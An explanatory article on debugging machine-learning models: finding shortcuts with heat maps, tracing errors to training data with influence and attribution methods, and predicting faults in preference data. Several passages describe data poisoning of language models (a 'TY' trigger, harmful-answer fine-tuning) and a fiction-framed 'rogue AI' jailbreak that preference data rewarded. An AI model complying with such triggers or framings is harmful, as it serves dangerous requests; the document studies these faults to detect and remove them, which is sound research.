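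Two features require four model outputs. Twenty would require more than a million, so tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of combinations. (Researchers also use this averaging to divide up a gap in outcomes between groups of people.)

### From single heat maps to a diagnosis

A heat map explains a single prediction, and a shortcut may affect very few predictions. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to recognize positive film reviews after deleting every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". The model learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy on test sentences containing it fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so a developer who read 20 explanations at random would have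 at best an even chance of seeing it. Studies that show people only the affected examples therefore make explanations look more useful than they are.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heat maps for a whole dataset into a few groups for a person to look at. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied SpRAy to classifiers of everyday photos from the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output. At each neuron, LRP divides the neuron's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

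SpRAy shrinks these heat maps to a common size, links the ones that resemble each other, and divides the resulting network into groups with few links between them. It determines the number of groups by computing numbers called eigenvalues from the links and looking for a large jump between one and the next.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one older type of classifier produced four groups of heat maps for horse photos. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a copyright tag, one in upright photos and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, which nobody had noticed in the benchmark of 9,963 images. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that a photo showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

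A neural network trained on the same photos ignored the tag but recognized some aeroplanes by the strips of padding, usually plain blue, that made their photos square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with SpRAy. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes free tools for repeating the horse analysis.

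*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Piazentin Ono et al., 2024) uses heat maps to build slices. Many image networks compute a separate list of activations for each region of a picture. AttributionScanner averages these lists, weighting each region by its heat-map score, and then clusters the averages. This groups pictures in which the model relied on similar things. When a user marks whether the model relied on the right or the wrong feature in one slice, the tool estimates how likely it is that the model relied on the wrong feature in each of the others.

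Their first example was a classifier that recognized grey hair in photos of celebrities with 98% accuracy. In several slices where it got every photo right, the heat maps highlighted mouths or eyes. Tools that search for errors would miss these slices, but the model might fail on such photos if mouths stopped correlating with hair colour. In a slice with 72% accuracy, the heat maps highlighted the background, and two other slices contained wrong labels. The diagnoses involving facial features and the background depend on the heat maps being reliable.

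### Which planted faults do heat maps reveal?

Adebayo and colleagues tested that reliability in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using the three classes of fault described earlier. They scored how similar the heat maps looked, with 1 meaning identical.

| Planted fault | What the heat maps revealed |
|---|---|
| **Data:** every bird against sky, every dog against bamboo | All 15 methods gave weight to the background (0.78 to 0.98 similarity to a reference map of it). |
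| **Data:** wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much as they did when its label was right (0.73 to 0.99). |
| **Model:** weights reset to random values, starting from the last layer | Maps from guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, PatternNet and some forms of LRP barely changed. |
| **Input:** pictures of clothes given to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothes. |

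The third result shows that those methods are unsuitable for finding damaged weights. If a map stays the same when the last layers contain random numbers, it can't depend on what those layers had learned. The fourth shows that judging maps by eye is risky. When the team gave images of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, its gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from the network trained on clothes. But the two networks' rankings of the pixels had a correlation of 0.001, so there was almost no agreement about which pixels mattered.

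The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photos, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, mostly because the predictions were wrong and seldom because of the heat maps. For the model that used the background as a shortcut, most people noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected. Even so, its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 across the three attribution methods, and some people recommended it.

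### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows where to look on a heat map. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis, and recognize dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

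They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding it to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class with the shortcut. In the clean networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% of predictions switched.

Heat maps highlighted the shortcut when it was visible and the researchers knew to look for it. On hand X-rays, the maps for networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the maps for clean networks, given the same tagged images, scored 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photos, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag in those photos was not evidence of reliance. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

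Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the maps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the four methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert a developer. But the lower figures count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. That difference is hard to interpret, because two clean networks trained separately would also give somewhat different maps.

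A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, tested more directly whether anyone would notice. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Some participants saw heat maps, and others saw influential training examples or scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, such as the tag. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

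| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who hadn't been warned, all three explanations lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The training examples didn't help people tell the models apart, since the clean model also got a 3. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. The warning told them which concept to check, and TCAV can only test concepts that someone supplies.

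Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy in this test, and 50% is no better than guessing.

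Using heat maps from integrated gradients, the detector was right for 72% to 83% of images of simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% of images of three-dimensional ones. Using influential training examples, it was right for 80% to 89% of the flat shapes and 68% to 87% of the three-dimensional ones. Using a method that extracts concepts from the activations, it was right for 71% to 74% and 57% to 72%, respectively. For the three-dimensional shapes, the heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images that didn't contain it and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person might have noticed.

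The two results are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues measured whether a person with one model would notice a problem, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanations contain any trace of it. The detector was trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to find. A developer who has a single suspect model and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no comparable set of labelled examples.

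### When heat maps highlight whatever stands out

A newer study, *Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on the horse example. They trained classifiers on 9,600 photos of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photos where it no longer predicted the animal.

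The team then made heat maps with five methods, including the LRP settings from the horse study. For all three groups of networks, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't involve the network, produced similar maps.

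All five methods did give the watermark slightly more importance when it was informative, a difference that a trained detector could pick up but a person would miss. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings and ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so other set-ups may do better. The horse diagnosis still holds because cutting and pasting the tag changed the predictions, but on this evidence the highlighted tag alone would not have justified it.

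The methods also disagreed with each other. Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, which changed neither the pictures nor the accuracy of the networks trained on them. One version of LRP still gave the watermarked area more importance than the same area without a watermark, but another version now gave it less. The second version apparently responds to the size of the pixel values, which are low for a bright watermark on the reversed scale. A developer with two conflicting maps has no correct map to check them against, so changing the feature and running the model again is more useful than producing a third map.

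### Unknown shortcuts in 2026

Several recent tools use explanations or data to give developers a short list of candidate shortcuts, described in words. Some then test the candidates on the model.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a tool that silences pieces of a recording to find the tenth that matters most to the classifier. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those pieces, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts. A concept stays on the list if at least three of the six models support it.

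In the tests, each of five classifiers was trained on clips in which its target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter or a car with a man's voice. Four of the five learned to rely on the accompanying sound. The balanced accuracy of the liquids classifier, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the accompanying woman's voice. The tool clearly named three of the four shortcuts, but described the wind behind birdsong only as "continuous sound". It listed none of the five accompanying sounds for classifiers trained without them. However, its list for the applause classifier trained without laughter included "explosion", which was mislabeled applause, and "beep", which was probably music cut off abruptly, so somebody still has to listen to the clips.

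Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, went further for text and tested each candidate by intervention. They worked with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a model uses the word. UNMASK finds out in four steps:

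1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it.
2. Statistical tests, repeated on held-out examples, keep the patterns that go with a label.
3. The tool looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, a second one checks the result, and the tool measures how far the prediction moves.

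BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, UNMASK found no pattern that the model used. When a text contains several patterns, the rewriting normally removes them together, so UNMASK may attribute the effect of one pattern to another.

For images, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to search inside transformers for shortcuts, which are concepts that the model links to a class but that rarely appear with it in unbiased data. The search found shortcuts for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on everyday photos. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) shows how to map where unknown cues lie in an image if the developer already knows which sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, the cues relate to. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) does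 not need labels for such attributes, and it uses the shortcuts it finds to guide retraining.

Developers can now find many shortcuts without suspecting them in advance, as long as a language model can describe them or the network represents them as recognizable concepts. Detecting shortcuts in general remains an unsolved problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many simpler directions, have shown promise when the shortcut is simple but often fail on unfamiliar kinds of data. The hardest shortcuts to find are probably those based on cues people have no name for, such as whatever allowed a network to recognize a hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

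## Which training examples taught the model the error?

Once the developers of the invented X-ray classifier know that it relies on the marker, they can use training data attribution to look for the images that taught it to. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, defined an example's contribution by asking how the model's prediction would change if the example had been missing from the training data:

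contribution = behaviour of the model trained without the example − behaviour of the model trained on everything

The behaviour that developers trace back to training examples can be any number they can compute from the model, such as its loss on one missed case of pneumonia or the activity of one component. If leaving an image out of training would lower the loss on the missed case, that image helped cause the miss.

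Developers could directly measure each training example's effect on the error by retraining the model without that example. For 20,000 images, this would take several times 20,000 training runs, because randomness in training makes models differ slightly even when they are trained on the same data. Most attribution methods therefore estimate each example's effect from the finished model.

### The influence function

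Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over n examples, so each example has a weight of 1/n in the average. The influence function predicts how the best parameters would shift if one example's weight changed slightly. The derivation has five steps:

1. An example's gradient, g, is the rate at which its loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples average to zero. Some examples pull a parameter up, others pull it down, and the pulls cancel.
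2. Raising one example's weight by a small amount ε adds ε × g to the average. The pulls no longer cancel, so the parameters move.
3. As they move, the average gradient changes too. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that describes how fast it changes, or how sharply the loss curves. The parameters settle where H × (change in parameters) + ε × g = 0.
4. Solving this equation gives: change in parameters = −ε × H⁻¹ × g.
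5. Removing an example takes its weight from 1/n to 0, so ε = −1/n.

Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the predicted change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × test gradient × H⁻¹ × g

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, an estimate of the mean of the values 0, 0, 0 and 4. The loss for each value is half its squared distance from the estimate, and the best estimate is 1. The gradient for the value 4 is 1 − 4 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 4 changes the estimate by ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75. But the mean of 0, 0 and 0 is 0, so the true change is −1.

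The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of all four values, but removing the value 4 also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining three quarters gives −1. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 values, the prediction for any one of them is 0.1% too small.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. They trained it to read handwritten digits and picked a test digit it got wrong. For the 500 training images with the most influence on that digit, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes when they removed each image and retrained the model.

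The Hessian takes the most computation. For a network with seven million parameters, it would have 49 trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never build it. They compute H⁻¹ × (test gradient) once, using a procedure that only requires multiplying the Hessian by one list of numbers at a time, and then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

### What the estimate means for a neural network

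The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, which leaves the formula undefined (*Steering by Influence*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers now replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no downward curvature. They also add a small constant, called damping, so that no direction is completely flat.

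Even with these changes, the estimates often disagree with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found five reasons for this:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may end at a different solution, whereas the formula describes a solution close to the current one.
- Damping keeps the predicted parameters closer to the current ones.
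- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Part of what changes in retraining is then simply the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extends a straight line from the current parameters, although the true response curves.
- Software computes H⁻¹ × (test gradient) only approximately.

The starting point, damping and early stopping explained most of the disagreement in every task tested. For most networks, the linear approximation and inexact computation together added an error at least ten times smaller.

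Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict fairly accurately how the finished network would change if one example lost its weight while the network's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to what they are now. This quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, still helps developers find mislabelled images, since the network can fit them only by distorting something else. It is less help in deciding what to delete, because it doesn't measure the effect of retraining. A high score for a marked X-ray shows that the current classifier depends on it, but a classifier retrained from scratch without it could learn the same shortcut from the other marked X-rays.

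### Estimates for large models

A language model has billions of parameters and may be trained on billions of documents, so every practical method simplifies the formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each.

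*TRAK* (2023) trains several models on random subsets of the data and computes each example's gradient in each model. It then multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which shortens it from millions of entries to perhaps a few thousand while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. The remaining calculation is then as easy as for a small linear model, and TRAK averages each example's scores over the models.

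*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) tested TRAK on a small problem where exact answers were available, and found that compressing the gradients more made it less accurate. TRAK correctly identified the most helpful training example in 68% of cases with 1,350 numbers per gradient, 44% with 900, and 26% with 450.

Gradient similarity compares the gradient of a training example with that of the test case, without using the curvature. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also lowers the loss on the test case. TracIn adds up these comparisons over several stages of training. The simplest version favours short texts, because their gradients tend to be larger. Comparing only the directions of the gradients reduces this problem.

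### Attribution from activations

Other methods compare what the model computes on a training document with what it computes on the test case. The most basic one scores the document by how similar the activations at its last token are to those at the test case's last token. This takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but the activations only show how the model represents a text, not what training on that text would change.

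*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing. For each example, the method records the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the request. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to make the response more likely. It joins the activations and gradient into one list per example, then compares these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The method uses one layer, usually the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.

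Li and colleagues tested it on planted faults in three language models. In one test they fine-tuned (trained further) each model on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 in which an assistant answers a harmful request. Llama 2 7B had complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after training on ordinary examples alone, and now complied with all of them. In another test, 250 of 5,000 instructions began with the letters "TY" and taught the model to respond with a different sentiment. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na. These are the shares of planted examples among the 100 top-ranked ones for Llama 2:

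| Planted fault | Representation gradient tracing | Best gradient-based method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 99.6% | 42.5% | 5% |
| "TY" trigger | 99.9% | 8.5% | 5% |
| Wrong symbol for silver | 93.9% | 39.1% | 10% |

The method can also score single words. When a model claimed that element 47 is Na, it highlighted "Na" in the training sentences responsible.

These results show that the method finds the planted group, which is easier than finding causes. The harmful examples are all alike and differ from the rest, so sorting the data by content would also separate them, and a text search would find every instruction that starts with "TY". Li and colleagues did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

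### Resembling an error and causing it

A training example can resemble an error without having caused it. For example, when the X-ray classifier misses a patient's pneumonia at the clinic, the most similar training images are other clinic X-rays. Some of these show equally faint pneumonia and are labeled correctly, so they pushed the classifier towards the right answer. The images that caused the miss include many marked X-rays from the referral hospital, which may look nothing like the patient's X-ray.

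Koh and Liang found the same thing with handwritten digits. Some training images of a 7 made their model less likely to recognize a particular test image as a 7, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. A comparison of pixels would have counted every training 7 as helpful. Unlike such a comparison, the influence function gives more influence to examples that the model fits badly, and to examples that pull the parameters in a direction that few other examples constrain.

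To show that examples caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced into OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After training on preference data (pairs of responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred), the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

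For each of 150 harmful requests, Goodfire ran the model's responses from before and after this training through the earlier version of the model, and subtracted the old response's average activations from the new one's. Averaging these differences gave a direction, the probe, which represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, Goodfire then subtracted the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed along the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

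Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining the model cut harmful responses by 63%. Ranking the pairs by gradients, or with a language model that judged toxicity, led to smaller reductions. When the fewest pairs were removed, however, both alternatives did better than the probe. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The result may not carry over to other behaviours, since similar filtering of OLMo 3's training data had little effect on most of the behaviours tested.

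### Scores for groups of documents

Goodfire removed thousands of pairs at once because, as with the five mislabelled cars, changing a single example may make almost no difference. The estimated influence of one document is therefore mostly noise, and averaging over a group reduces the noise. If the errors of 10,000 scores are independent, the error of their average is 100 times smaller than that of a single score. A developer also learns more from a group that can be described, such as "customer-service conversations", than from a list of documents. Gopher, a tool for finding the data behind unfair predictions, scores subsets that can be described for this reason.

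The influence function makes it easy to score a group, since the predicted effect of removing the group is the sum of the predictions for its members. This sum can be badly wrong. In the example with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, the formula predicts that removing one 0 raises the estimate by 0.25, so removing all three should raise it by 0.75. It actually rises by 3, from 1 to 4. The prediction is too low because the formula scores each 0 as though the other two were still in the data.

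In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used group scores to map which kinds of text support which abilities in OLMo 3 7B. The model's developer, the research institute Ai2, has published its training data, about 1.26 billion documents. The team used an existing classification of web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They estimated how much each of the 5.68 million sampled documents influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks, then averaged these estimates within each bin to get the group scores.

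The three benchmarks that test science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge had similar maps, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between their bin scores. The fourth, SocialIQA, asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and its correlations with the others were 0.22 or less. Its highest-scoring bin, which combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support, scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and 7.3 below average for social-science knowledge.

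These scores describe an average document in a bin, not the bin's total contribution. The largest bin in the full training data is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a tiny bin with a very high score may have taught the model little.

Matlin and colleagues then tested the map by intervention. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, which means training it further to make chosen documents less likely. For each topic they made the model forget either its most influential documents or random documents on the same topic. This matched random control shows whether the scores add anything to knowing the topic. Matlin and colleagues report how much more accuracy the model lost with the influential documents:

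| Benchmark | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified documents that matter for SocialIQA, though the effect is small. For science reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more harm than forgetting the high-scoring ones. Targeted forgetting also had selective effects in two other open models, but different bins stood out, so the map from OLMo 3 may not apply to other models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) notes that the results don't provide a simple recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning.

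Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for training without the documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in their position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, that a suppressed behaviour can return after further training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. They recommend unlearning only for screening candidates before a retraining test.

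### Tests with planted facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on language models using invented facts that a model could have learned from only one place. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B on documents stating, for example, that a made-up function always returns the same value. They then asked for that value in a new format and checked whether an attribution method ranked the relevant documents first. If N documents state the fact, the method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

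The benchmark varies one property of the data at a time. When the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, which are documents in the same format as the question but about an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and hurt EK-FAC too. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Real training data contain a lot of repetition and many similar but irrelevant documents, so methods that pass simpler tests may do much worse in practice.

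Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. Second, the standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth, so the tokens that taught a fact contribute less to the score as the model learns it. Using the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of the loss removes the factor.

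The researchers tried both remedies on plain gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Recall improved as follows:

| Gradient of | Average over all tokens | Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

They also tested the log-odds on an existing benchmark of real facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 8% with the usual scores and by 40% with the log-odds. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so how many tokens to keep probably depends on the data. The benchmark's answers are all one token long, so it is a poor guide to long responses.

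BM25, a keyword search that ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with the question, did well on the invented facts throughout, partly because each fact has a unique name to search for. A developer tracing a chatbot's habit of agreeing with the user would have no such name and could not count on shared words.

Whole documents can be too coarse a unit for natural faults as well. Matlin and colleagues' position paper describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to trace a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless texts. When the researchers instead penalized small clusters of high-scoring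 tokens, which made up about 2% of all tokens, during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

### How far do the methods agree?

If all methods gave similar rankings, developers could use the cheapest one. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, covering seven base models and five tasks. The methods drew on four sources of information: gradients, the model's activations, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. The study measured agreement in three ways:

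- **Representation:** whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another.
- **Ranking:** whether their scores put all the training documents in a similar order.
- **Pairs:** whether one method's scores predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher.

Methods that use the same source of information mostly agreed on representation and on pairs, but less on ranking. Methods that use different sources agreed little on any measure. On pairs, where guessing gives 50%, only word-overlap and embedding methods agreed with each other more than 65% of the time. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings had a correlation close to zero. The pattern held across models, so it doesn't come from one unusual network.

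The figures for pairs may make the methods look better than they are. The test fits a separate weight for each test case, and that weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked all documents in exactly opposite orders would count as predicting each other perfectly. This may help explain why plain gradient similarity and the full influence function did well on pairs while their rankings were almost uncorrelated.

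The documents ranked highest by word overlap often matched on instructions and templates that recur throughout a dataset. Gradients and embeddings tended to group examples with a similar structure or kind of response, but they also grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. A developer investigating why a model refuses too often could therefore get documents about cutoff dates.

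Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the rankings with the results of retraining, so their study can't show which method is right. They warn that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they already want to make. When two methods attribute an error to different documents, a developer can remove each method's top-ranked documents in turn, retrain, and compare the results with a matched random control.

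## Can a fault in preference data be found before training?

Attribution methods need a trained model that already misbehaves. If developers could find the fault in the data before training, they would avoid a wasted training run and might catch problems that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers have tried this on preference data, the pairs of preferred and rejected responses used to train chatbots.

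### How pairs become behaviour

A common way to train on such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss, averaged over all of them:

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as Δ increases.

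The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference. Suppose people prefer well-researched answers, and these often contain links. A model can then lower its loss by answering more carefully or just by adding links, and adding links is probably easier to learn.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about the best solution to this kind of training problem:

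new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

They treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. If links add 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.25, a response with links becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, relative to an otherwise identical response without them. Adding the terms this way means assuming that the concepts are independent, which matters for repairs.

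### Reading the data through the model

Bhalla and colleagues look for these terms before preference training begins. They run the model on every preference pair and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split its activations into simpler directions called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as refusals or bold text. Their SAE had about 65,000 latents, many of them very narrow, so they merged latents that tend to be active together into 814 clusters and used these as the concepts.

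They applied the method mainly to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 published and used to train its Olmo 3 models. The dataset-wide version has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response contains them.
2. Score each pair on each latent: +1 if the latent appears only in the preferred response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the latents in a concept.
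3. Subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score inside the group.

For example, suppose a group of 400 pairs is about weapons. A refusal latent appears only in the preferred response in 80 pairs and only in the rejected response in 240, so its average is (80 − 240) ÷ 400 = −0.4. If the average across the other pairs is +0.1, the gap is −0.5, which suggests that training on these pairs will make the model refuse less.

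The first step has to ignore which response contains a concept. Otherwise it would collect pairs with the same preference, and the third step's result would only reflect how the groups were made. The subtraction is needed because preferred responses are often longer, and almost any latent is more likely to appear in a longer response.

With more than 400,000 combinations of a concept and a group, some gaps will be large by chance, as with slices. The tool therefore splits the data in half and drops any combination whose gap has opposite signs in the two halves. An accidental gap has a 50% chance of passing that check. By default, the tool also ranks the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two gaps, which is a stronger safeguard.

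A second version groups the pairs by the concepts in their prompts, because a dataset-wide preference for refusals could be good or bad, depending on whether the refused requests are dangerous or harmless. In both versions, a language model describes the clusters in words, and a person reads the examples behind the top-ranked combinations.

### What the reported accuracy measures

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. In the dataset-wide version, the predicted shifts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts actually changed (R² = 0.9). This figure doesn't measure what share of faults the method finds or what share of its warnings are correct. The prediction and the check use the same SAE, so both would miss a change that no latent captures.

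For the version that groups pairs by prompt, R² was only 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a lower figure, since these clusters often cover about 0.1% of the data and may hardly affect the model. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports only the 0.9, although most of its surprising examples come from the prompt-based version. Those examples have separate support, because the team measured each behaviour directly and found more of it after training.

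Goodfire employs the researchers and is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for model developers, so the company has an interest in the results. It argues that its approach works better than having a language model read the dataset, because such a reading relies on guesses about what training will teach the model. The announcement includes no test of that claim.

### What the pairs in Dolci taught

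The dataset-wide version found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, many of which use fiction as an excuse. In one prompt quoted by Goodfire, the user introduces a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a dealer who sells a certain substance. The preferred response complies, and the rejected one refuses. When asked to explain, supposedly for a thriller, how a character had made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before preference training but tried to help afterwards.

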